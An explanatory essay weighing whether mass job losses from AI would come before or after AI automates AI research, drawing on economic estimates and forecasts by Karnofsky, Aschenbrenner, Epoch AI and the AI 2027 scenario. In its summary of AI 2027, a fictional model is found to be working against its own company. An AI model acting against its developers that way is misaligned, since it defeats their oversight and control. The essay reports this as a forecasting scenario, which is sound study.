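# Whether mass job losses from AI would come before or after AI automates AI research

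## The two events and why their order matters

AI companies use AI for a growing share of their own research, and other employers are trying it on work they used to pay people to do. If both trends continue long enough, the first leads to the automation of AI research, after which AI systems could build their successors without human researchers, and the second leads to job losses large enough to raise national unemployment rates. Forecasters, economists and people inside the AI companies disagree about which would come first and whether months or decades would separate them.

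Each event would come at the end of a series of stages, and a fair amount of the disagreement about which comes first is due to people having different stages in mind.

### From assistance to full automation

AI research covers all the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how much of the company's work its Claude models now do, divides this work into engineering and research proper. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training runs in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Skill at making those choices is called research taste.

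*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, breaks the work down in more detail. It lists more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to watching a training run for faults, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement). A lab can be at 4 on some tasks and 1 on others, so no single rating can describe how automated AI research is.

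Automation starts with assistance. A researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code or, later on, gives a task to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps on its own, and checks the result. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude models, the time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later.

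The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named the next milestone the Automated Coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defined this as AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the test had become whether an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test is easier to meet, because a company could prefer to keep the AI even if its engineers were still doing a lot of good work.

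Another stage is an AI researcher that works under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, a junior version called a "research intern". It carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that this later system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI still plans for people to supervise it. These stages need not arrive in order. Shortly before OpenAI announced its intern, the AI Futures Project still listed the Automated Coder as a future event.

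AI research is fully automated when an AI can design, build and train its own successor without humans doing any of the research. If each successor then builds a better system, the process is called recursive self-improvement. This could eventually lead to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work.

Progress could stall at any of these stages for a long while. AI that codes perfectly lets a lab run experiments faster but doesn't help it choose better ones, which is why the AI Futures Project models coding and research taste separately. Bottlenecks also limit the overall speedup, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If engineering takes 80 percent of the time behind a typical advance and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 20 percent still takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes only five times as fast. A task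 that still needs people and holds back everything else is a weak link. Anthropic has already run into one, since its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Computing power also limits AI research, because a lab can test only as many ideas as its chips allow. Nobody knows how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If this number is below 1 for research labor and computing power, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on research output, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon be held back by the shortage of chips.

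Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, thinks the step from engineering to research is smaller than it sounds. He argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that very little of this takes inspiration. But he grants that it is not yet clear how much of research itself AI can take over.

### From exposure to lasting unemployment

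For work in general, the sequence begins with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Exposure figures are not forecasts of job losses, though readers often treat them that way. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted American workers by exposure, using payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent overall. An employer whose staff get more done may need fewer of them, or it may lower its prices and sell so much more that it hires. There is also an adoption lag, the interval between AI being able to do a task and organizations using it widely for that task. During this lag, a highly exposed job can still be quite safe.

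Labor displacement occurs when AI takes over work, and it includes people whom nobody hires as well as people who lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations that came mostly from reduced hiring, with no comparable gap among experienced workers. A firm can shrink this way for years without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Layoffs require more from the AI, which has to do enough of a job that the firm no longer needs the person holding it.

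Mass labor displacement means enough job loss from AI to raise a country's unemployment rate by several percentage points for a year or more. That is a high bar. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI making truck drivers unnecessary in the United States, more than 3 million people by his count, and expects that they would find other jobs. The American labor force is about 170 million, so even if all of these drivers lost work in the same month, the unemployment rate would rise by less than two percentage points, then fall as they found other work.

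Technological unemployment is harder still to reach. It means lasting unemployment because machines are better than people at nearly all the work people could be paid for. A country could go through several years of mass displacement and then recover as people moved into caring for others or intricate manual work. Karnofsky argues that for the unemployment to last, AI and robots would have to be better at those jobs too. He therefore sees a solid chance that AI able to automate science would arrive before AI that leaves low-skilled workers without any work they could be paid for.

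In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict large waves of job displacement before AI takes over research. They and Karnofsky could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because Karnofsky is writing about lasting unemployment, while Erdil and Barnett are writing about disruption on the way to it.

### Low marks and high marks

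Much depends on the choice of stage. A low threshold for automating research, for example, is AI writing most of a leading lab's code. Anthropic crossed that threshold at some point between February 2025, before which Claude's share of the code that went into the company's products and systems was in the low single digits, and May 2026, by which time it was above 80 percent.

A low threshold for the effect on jobs is a measurable employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how far these workers' employment is below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. Because it grew only four points in those eleven months, it very probably opened before February 2025, rather than growing from nothing to 15 percent by July. AI wrote almost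 none of Anthropic's code in February 2025, so by the low thresholds for both events, the effect on jobs very probably came first.

The timing is also a reason to distrust that mark. If the gap opened when AI wrote so little code even at an AI company, other causes may well have contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and report that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT came out.

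Now take the high marks, full automation and mass displacement. By late 2026 neither had happened. Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", and Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no widespread, economy-wide displacement in records running to June. Mixing the marks gives whatever answer one likes:

| Mark for research | Mark for jobs | Order as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
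| AI writes most of a lab's code | Employment gap among young workers | Both reached, jobs probably first |
| AI writes most of a lab's code | Mass displacement | Research first |
| Full automation | Employment gap among young workers | Jobs first |
| Full automation | Mass displacement | Neither reached |

Most of the serious argument is about the bottom row, where definitions still vary somewhat. The forecasting newsletter Planned Obsolescence warns that changing the definition can double or triple the predicted wait when a forecast is only a few years out. It counts research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed, which is a looser standard than "no human doing any of the research work."

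The newsletter also distinguishes three thresholds. At adequacy, AI could make at least some progress without people, which machinery has never done in farming. At parity, losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people, which is roughly the Automated Coder test applied to research as a whole. At supremacy, removing the people would speed up progress. The author guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it has not already, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. A wave of layoffs between adequacy and supremacy would come after automated research if adequacy is the threshold used, but before it if supremacy is.

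### What depends on the order

Job losses may be the only warning about AI that reaches most voters, because they are hard to miss while the automation of AI research happens out of sight. Erdil and Barnett expect job losses to change public opinion of AI profoundly before the technology has its largest effects. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says it is entirely possible that automating AI research would speed up progress dramatically without most of the public and most policymakers really noticing, at least early on.

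If mass job losses come while humans still do AI research, voters have a motive to act, and governments can tell AI companies, whose staff understand the work, to slow it down or stop. Anthropic expects that after full automation, the pace of research will depend on computing power and on how fast the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently, with people mostly checking what the systems do. Job losses at that point might cause just as much anger, but they would come too late to serve as a warning before AI companies automated the research.

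If mass layoffs come only after AI automates AI research, how long governments have to respond depends on how fast AI improves from there. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60 percent chance within three years. In the slower cases, governments might still have time to act even if layoffs came a year after full automation.

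The order also matters because early job losses could delay the automation of AI research. They are one of the likelier reasons for governments to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI research will be automated leave out any such slowdown, because the project assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Whether a delay would make anyone safer depends partly on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI says one reason to build an automated researcher is that it could also work on alignment. There is some early support for this. In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they achieved 97 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not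 carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The hope is for a period in which AI is capable enough to help with alignment but not so capable that relying on it is dangerous. Clark gives a hypothetical example of how this period might end. If an alignment technique is 99.9 percent accurate and its errors compound with each generation of AI, accuracy falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. OpenAI raises a similar concern, saying it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

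A political reaction could lengthen this period by delaying more powerful systems while researchers use the ones they have, but it could also shorten it. Anthropic fears a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up, and those developers would presumably spend less of the period on alignment. A ban on using AI for AI research would also stop the alignment work if it made no exceptions.

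The AI Futures Project's forecasters, among others, expect AI companies to automate their own research before AI has displaced most other workers. Erdil and Barnett think AI will automate other jobs first or at about the same time, because an AI that could do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect job losses to come slowly because adoption is slow. But Narayanan says in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* that software engineers and AI researchers have been the first to face the question of how to adapt.

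## The view that AI research is automated first

Holden Karnofsky, in an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, on October 7, 2021, disputed the idea that AI will cause unemployment soon but won't build its own successors until much later, which people who follow AI casually tend to believe. He based his argument on how capable AI would have to be to keep people out of work permanently.

### What lasting unemployment would take

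Karnofsky lists several jobs that would still be open to displaced truck drivers, besides caring for others and intricate manual work. AI companies might pay them to produce training examples in areas where AI systems struggle. They could also interview neighbors for surveys that need data unavailable online, or work on small, picturesque farms. If automation elsewhere made the country much richer, people would have more to spend on this work, so the jobs could pay quite well.

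Low-skilled workers would therefore be unable to find any paid work only if AI and robots were extremely capable. The machines would need to do everything that, say, a tenth of the population can do, which takes language, logic, fine motor control and some ability to deal with people. Karnofsky suspects that this isn't far from AI that can do everything a successful scientist or engineer does. He thinks the automated scientist could even come first, because science may not require the same motor and social skills. He calls this kind of AI PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. It could cause an explosion in productivity while everyone still had at least one skill worth paying for.

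Someone who expects AI to replace laborers decades before it replaces scientists may just be assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. Karnofsky thinks this assumption largely explains why people usually expect laborers to be replaced first.

*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* (TAI stands for transformative AI) supports the first half of his argument. It gives examples of advantages that people would keep even once very capable AI was used everywhere, and it rejects the forecast that labor's share of income could fall to zero. It also rejects the assumption, which it attributes to many economists, that AI will mostly help workers rather than replace them.

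But mass displacement can be temporary. Karnofsky addresses this in a parenthesis, saying he sees no case that AI would cause anything importantly different from the job destruction and creation that goes on all the time. This is plausible for truck drivers, but less so if AI takes over many kinds of office work within two or three years, because displaced bookkeepers can't move into customer support if AI has just taken that over too. The American unemployment rate would rise by three percentage points if about five million more people were out of work at once, and his essay doesn't rule that out before AI can do science.

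Karnofsky also had doubts about the science half. Three weeks later, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called full automation the weakest point in his series of essays on how AI could transform the world this century. If even a few parts of science still need people, those parts limit how fast the rest can go, and the explosion may not come.

### Why economic figures might give no warning

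In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, argued against measuring the arrival of advanced AI by the economic growth it would cause, as forecasters often did at the time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, proposed calling AI's takeoff slow if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one. Kokotajlo cared instead about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thought it could easily come before growth picked up.

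Economic growth speeds up only after AI acquires the necessary abilities and businesses put them to use. The point of no return also depends on certain abilities and a delay, but there is no particular reason for either to be the same. Speeding up a whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, along with new products, testing and factories. A political faction could find a single brilliant AI adviser worth a million dollars a day to run. Governments in a cold war might also hoard their best systems, so that businesses couldn't buy them at any price. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, robots and self-driving cars take years to be widely deployed while research advances rapidly, and world growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

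Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel, though he warns against relying much on such analogies. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output only began to accelerate noticeably around 1850. Anyone who waited for growth to accelerate before recognizing Europe's power would have been about 150 years late.

Much of the argument also applies to unemployment, which is another late effect of AI and also depends on many employers. Cost is the clearest example. If the first AI that can do a researcher's job costs hundreds of dollars an hour to run, an AI lab might pay for it while an insurance company keeps its clerks. But employment can react faster than growth, because a firm that expects to need fewer people can stop hiring before AI has increased its output. Kokotajlo also thought the point of no return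 could come years before or years after growth speeds up. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust growth as a warning sign, but it only weakly supports the view that AI research is automated first.

### One job, done entirely on computers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on aligning superintelligence at OpenAI, released *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, a book-length case that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people) was only a few years away. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on what would happen next, he wrote, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He therefore had much less to defend than Karnofsky, whose claim was about science in general, a lot of which happens in laboratories.

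Aschenbrenner argues that AI researchers at the leading labs do their entire job on computers, so automating it doesn't require the robotics or hands-on biology experiments that skeptics often point to. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them, interpret the results and start again. He also thinks the ideas are simpler than outsiders imagine. Some of the last decade's biggest advances came from adding a step that normalizes the numbers inside a network, from adding a layer's input back to its output, and from fixing a bug.

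Once AI can do this job, a lab can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab in 2024. The efficiency of AI algorithms had been roughly tripling each year, and he thinks automated researchers could fit ten years of this progress into one. That would be a 100,000-fold improvement, comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high schooler.

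He expects a million times more research effort to make progress only ten times faster because he allows for bottlenecks, above all the limited computing power for experiments. He argues that automated researchers would use this computing power at least ten times better than people do. They could check every line of code before running anything, test ideas on small models first, and learn which experiments are a waste of time.

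The most compelling objection Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading labs, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of computing power. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips won't achieve much. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the labs know. This may well be true, but it doesn't establish how much a lab would gain from more researchers and the same chips.

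He does a rough calculation to address the concern that ideas get harder to find. At the trend rate, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years, and he guesses that research effort at a leading lab grew about tenfold over such a period. If the same relationship holds for automated researchers, a 100-fold gain in efficiency lets the lab run 100 times as many of them on the same chips, but the next 100-fold gain requires only ten times as many. Each round therefore goes faster than the last. However, the labs' computing power also grew enormously over those years. Some of the progress he credits to researchers may be due to the extra experiments they could run, which would make the loop weaker than his calculation suggests.

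AI research could be automated without much change in the rest of the economy. Economists often point out that automating 80 percent of the work people did in 1800 caused no mass unemployment, because workers moved into the remaining 20 percent, which then limited growth. Aschenbrenner agrees about the economy as a whole, but he argues that AI could take over all of one small occupation, AI research, while people are "still getting haircuts normally."

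Aschenbrenner expected the last tenth of the job to be hard to automate. On his slower schedule, AI works as an engineer with blind spots in 2026 or 2027 and speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A year later it does more than 90 percent of the work and speeds up research by a factor of more than three. By 2028 or 2029 that factor exceeds ten, and superintelligence follows. Automated researchers then remove whatever limitations had kept AI out of other thinking jobs, and after that they solve robotics. He allows that regulation might delay the automation of doctors' and lawyers' jobs, and that people may still want human nannies.

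Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI arriving so soon rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Even if his dates are wrong, Aschenbrenner could still be right about the order. A longer interval between his stages would weaken his argument about the order more, because employers would have time to use each new system before the labs finished the next.

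### Why AI research might be easy to automate

Aschenbrenner shows that automating one job might be enough, but not why that job should be automated early. *AI development as the first fully-automated job* (2025) argues that the reason is how much data current methods need. This reverses its author's earlier view that AI development would obviously be the last job to go, because an AI that could do it could then automate all the others. For most jobs, the data could take a long time to collect, and some of it would have to come from workers who fear for their livelihoods and might stall for as long as they can. AI developers accept the risk of automating themselves, and their own work gets the most effort because they know it best.

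*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons why the fictional AI company in its scenario has a model that is especially good at AI research. The company is trying to build such a model, it has a large stock of its own code to train on, and a computer can check whether code works.

Labs train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Automatic checking matters because this process has to tell success from failure. A computer can run a program against a set of tests thousands of times, but it has more trouble judging whether a salesperson handled a difficult client well or whether a line of research deserved the six months spent on it. In *AI 2027*, research taste remains hard to train even after AI has surpassed the best human coders, because feedback takes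 longer to arrive and there are fewer examples to learn from. Easy checking is therefore a much stronger reason to expect automated engineering soon than to expect automated research soon.

Failure also does less harm in research than in many other jobs. A researcher can succeed with one excellent idea and ninety-nine useless ones, but a surgeon could not work with that failure rate. So AI that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong may be useful in research before anyone would trust it with jobs where each mistake hurts somebody. Some research mistakes are still serious, though, because an error in a large training run can waste months on a large share of a company's chips.

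There are also few legal barriers to automating AI research. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to approve a treatment, however good its software is, but an AI lab can let software design an experiment and run it the same day.

Labs also have financial reasons to automate research first. They pay their best researchers very high salaries, so an automated researcher is worth having even if it is expensive to run. While chips are scarce, a lab must also choose between using them to serve customers and using them to improve its next model. It will lean toward research if it thinks that a better model will win it the whole market, or that a rival is a few months behind.

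Several of these points apply equally to other office jobs. Bookkeeping, translation and customer support happen on computers and face little regulation, and bookkeeping is fairly easy to check. AI research differs because the people automating it already have the data, understand the work and stand to gain the most. That is mainly a reason to expect companies to put more effort into automating it, and they can shift that effort to other jobs. In *AI 2027* the company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. A real company could do the same with accountants if it saw more profit there.

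### The AI 2027 storyline

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on April 3, 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is slightly ahead of its competitors. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates.

In the late 2026 of the AI 2027 scenario, AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones." Junior software engineers are in trouble because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work are making a fortune. The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year, and ten thousand people march against AI in Washington. The real 2026 partly resembled this, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations but no widespread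 displacement.

In 2027 research pulls away from everything else:

| Date in the story | AI research | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI matches the best human coders and works much faster | OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself |
| July 2027 | AI does most of the research, with people adding some taste and planning | OpenBrain sells a cheap remote worker, and hiring of programmers nearly stops |
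| August 2027 | AI matches the best human researchers and works much faster | The government offers job training and unemployment insurance |
| October 2027 | AI makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs of 2024, and unemployment is up about one point |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Access to the best model is expensive and restricted |
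| Mid-2028 | AI runs the company's research almost alone | The public gets the superintelligent model, and people lose their jobs |

The last two rows come from the darker of the story's two endings, in which OpenBrain carries on at full speed.

Mass displacement comes late in this scenario partly because OpenBrain holds back its best systems. In May 2027, officials in Washington ask whether there will be an economic crisis, and they are somewhat reassured that the company hasn't released the models that could cause one. The July release ends this delay, but by then the automation of AI research is far ahead of job displacement.

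The October figures are the hardest to believe. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year and remains well within its historic range. The cheap AI remote worker has been on sale for three months. For both figures to be right, most of the people it replaced must have found something else to do almost immediately, or their employers must have kept them on. If finding something else had taken them a year, mass displacement might have started before superintelligence, though still after AI had taken over AI research.

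Jobs also play a surprisingly small part in the politics. By July, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and the public regards AI as a plot by big tech companies to take its jobs. The White House knows this but presses on because it is afraid of losing to China. The main crisis comes in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators make stopping AI their top priority, some of them because of jobs. A committee of ten company and government representatives then decides whether to keep using the model. In one ending it votes six to four to continue, and in the other six to four to slow down, partly because of public pressure. So in this story public anger can still just barely change the outcome after AI has automated AI research.

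Even the job losses of 2028 don't immediately produce technological unemployment. Displaced workers move to special economic zones, where they earn very high salaries building factories under the AI's instructions. People realize they are obsolete only toward the end of 2029, when robots have filled the zones. Machines thus outdo people at practically everything about two years after taking over science, which is the order Karnofsky expected.

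Whether job losses come before superintelligence may depend on how fast AI improves. *AI 2027* describes AI going from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks in about a year, but treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. If the transition took five years, employers would have several years to put earlier systems to work, and the scenario's 2028 job losses might come well before superintelligence.

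### Whether an AI researcher could stay out of other offices

This view requires a period in which AI can do everything AI researchers do while most office workers still have their jobs. During that period, either AI can't do those office jobs or employers aren't using it for them.

An AI that could do AI research could probably do many other office jobs too. An AI researcher has to plan months of work, write clearly, use ordinary software and decide whose results to believe, and these skills are useful in most offices. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to become something like a drop-in remote worker, which a company could take on much as it takes on a new employee. Such a system would be useful to an insurer as well as to an AI lab. In *AI 2027*, the cheap model that OpenBrain releases in July is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and businesses immediately use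 it for remote jobs.

A narrower AI researcher is possible, though. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be far better at some things than at others, and labs may have to train for each skill separately. An AI could then be superb at designing experiments but hopeless at negotiating with suppliers. Research would clearly be automated first in that case, but this would cast doubt on the explosion in capabilities that is supposed to follow. If AI lacks other skills because each one needs its own data, automated researchers would face the same shortage when they tried to build a more general successor. They would first have to find a way for AI to learn from much less data. *AI 2027* assumes that they do, and by November 2027 its AI can teach itself almost any field from easily available material. If they don't, AI might become more competent only gradually, without an explosion, as one reply to *AI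 development as the first fully-automated job* describes.

Rough calculations from the numbers in *AI 2027* suggest that, if AI can do other jobs, a shortage of chips might not keep it out of them. In March 2027 OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run AI coders equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. At that rate, all of its chips together could do the work of 25 million people. Replacing five million workers, enough to add about three points to American unemployment if none of them found another job, would take a fifth of the company's computing power. The true share is probably lower, because AI works around the clock and most office work is easier than elite programming. OpenBrain could spare that much if it were willing to let its research slow down somewhat.

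The leading AI company would also be under pressure to sell its best systems, because it needs revenue to pay for chips and its competitors will sell theirs if it doesn't. The fictional company OpenBrain keeps its superhuman coder from the public for only about four months, then releases a cheaper version after other companies release their own models. Real companies might hold out for longer if a government asked them to, or if they thought they were months away from superintelligence, but secrecy seems likely to delay releases only briefly.

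Slow adoption by employers could lengthen the gap between the automation of AI research and mass job losses. An ordinary business has to connect the AI to its records, reorganize the work and settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. An AI lab has to do some of this too, but it has the relevant experts on its staff and far more reason to hurry. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in a supermarket chain's head office, would also barely affect AI progress.

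Delays of this kind support the view only if the last stages of automating research go quickly. Aschenbrenner's slower schedule allows roughly two years between an AI engineer with blind spots and a complete AI researcher. For part of that time, labs would have, and probably sell, systems that can do 90 percent of a researcher's job. Labs would still need researchers for the other 10 percent, but the same systems might be able to do all of a simpler job, so other employers could start dismissing people. Erdil and Barnett expect roughly this sequence.

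## The view that ordinary jobs go first, or at the same time

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the idea that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research. They had found versions of this idea in essays and interviews by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They agree that an AI that could do all research, even if used only for that, would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they don't think research would be the most valuable use of such an AI. They also think research takes so many different skills that an AI with all of them could already do most other jobs.

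### How much research is worth

Their economic argument starts by dividing past growth among its causes. Between 1988 and 2022, American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Roughly half of this came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of that to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett attribute about another 0.2 to publicly funded research, based on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Research therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or a fifth. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

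The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital, compared with $1 trillion in private research, and it spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the way to create the most value with AI is to automate what the economy spends the most on, which is ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett also compare how strongly output responds to labor and to research. They put this elasticity at about 0.6 for labor, so doubling labor would raise output by about 50 percent (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). For research it is probably about a fifth as large, so doubling research would raise output by only about 9 percent. These figures may miss many of the benefits of research, which are hard to trace. But Erdil and Barnett argue that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they consider an unsupported assumption, its elasticity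 would be about 0.3, half of labor's.

These figures measure the value of automating everything, but the first AI workers will be scarce. Suppose AI companies could supply as much labor as all of today's researchers do. Using this labor in research would double the research workforce and raise output by up to 9 percent. Spreading it across the whole economy would add 5 percent to the supply of labor and raise output by about 3 percent. The gap would narrow if the new researchers had to share the existing laboratories, but on Erdil and Barnett's numbers, research could well be the better place for the first AI workers.

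They answer that a company usually captures only a small part of what its research is worth. Competitors copy the idea and customers get a better product for the same price, so companies have less reason to use AI for research than its value to society would suggest. This is a good answer for research in general but a weaker one for AI research, because a lab that uses AI to improve its next model can sell that model and keep much of the benefit as long as it stays ahead of its competitors.

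AI companies also need not automate their largest market first. A company could earn most of its revenue from insurers and banks and still automate its own researchers before its customers' clerks.

### What a researcher's job takes

The argument about skills bears more directly on which comes first. If research were mostly abstract reasoning, such as writing code or proving theorems, AI models good at reasoning might replace scientists before shop workers or estate agents. O*NET, a database of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists and rates the importance of each. Erdil and Barnett guessed which of these tasks an AI could do with abstract reasoning alone.

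They counted six: standardizing drug doses, teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and advising doctors. Only standardizing drug doses is among the five most important tasks. The eight tasks they did not count include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples, and planning and directing studies of disease.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or someone physically present. Here too, much of the work required more than reasoning. To do all of it, an AI would have to use ordinary software, coordinate with teams of people, keep a complicated project on track for a long time and handle laboratory equipment. They think AI will have automated many routine jobs well before it can do all of these things.

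The sorting is rough. For example, they count conferring with health departments as pure reasoning, but later list coordination with people among the skills that research needs besides reasoning. Moving that task to the other column would help their case.

A bigger problem is that if a job counts as automated only when AI can do every part of it, many ordinary jobs will also last a long time. A shop worker, for example, stocks shelves, and an estate agent shows people around houses. The argument works best for jobs that consist of fairly short, repetitive tasks on a computer, such as data entry or simple customer support. There are enough of these jobs for mass displacement, but only if AI takes over a large share of them within a few years and the people who did them can't quickly find other work.

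Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over more and more tasks over several years or even decades, mainly because of growing computing power rather than cleverer research. They expect this to cause several waves of job losses across many industries, all before economic growth or medical progress becomes explosive. In their view, AI would greatly speed up science only after it had mastered messy practical work, and even then mostly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on.

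They expect these waves to shift public opinion early. They also advise AI companies that, for the foreseeable future, there is more money in AI that can browse the web, use commercial software and do standard office tasks than in AI that reasons like a Nobel laureate.

### Research that happens on computers

AI researchers do their whole job on computers, as Aschenbrenner pointed out. They don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples, so the comparison with medical scientists is much less convincing. Both jobs require people to run long projects, work with colleagues and judge which results matter, but so do many of the office jobs that are supposed to go first.

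Erdil and Barnett discuss AI research separately, but they argue mainly that a shortage of computing power would stop automated researchers from causing an explosion in AI progress. This could be true even if AI labs automated their researchers early. The shortage would reduce the effect of automating AI research without changing when it happened.

Another objection came from a reader of the essay, who argued that research could matter more strategically than economically. In this reader's view, competing countries would use AI for AI development, chip design, cyber operations and weapons before consumer services, even if consumer services were worth more money. The reader thought it more likely than not that AI research would be automated first and that this would lead to broader automation, but admitted to having thought about the question less than Epoch AI's researchers had.

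Another reader objected that research has contributed only a fifth of productivity growth partly because human researchers are so limited. It takes about 28 years to produce a scientist, few people can do the job, and those people can think hard for only several hours a day. AIs doing research wouldn't have these limits, so the past may be a poor guide to what they could contribute. The same reader argued that spending money on automating one narrow job leaves less for automating researchers, and that automated researchers could go on to automate 100,000 jobs. An AI company that believed this would automate research first, even if the market for research were small.

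Barnett replied that technological progress depends on more than research. Inventions also require tools, infrastructure and people who put them to use, and AI could do that work too. Barnett restated the thesis as the claim that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating all other labor would. This claim is easier to defend than the original essay, but it has less bearing on which happens first, because automating all other labor could raise output far more and still come second.

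A third complaint was about Erdil and Barnett's observation that software libraries and AI coding tools already automated a good deal of research programming without any explosion in science. The reader answered that the coding tools had only just become good, and that many organizations hadn't yet adapted to them. The essay's evidence is now out of date, since AI wrote most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

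### Gradual or sudden change

An older argument for expecting large economic effects before AI becomes extremely powerful doesn't depend on how valuable research is. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version sooner. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still change the world almost as much, so the world would already be in upheaval by the time the incredibly capable AI arrived.

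This reasoning underlies Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. At 3 percent growth, doubling takes more than 20 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary by any historical standard. Christiano expected the step from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI to take years, rather than months or decades, and put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70 percent.

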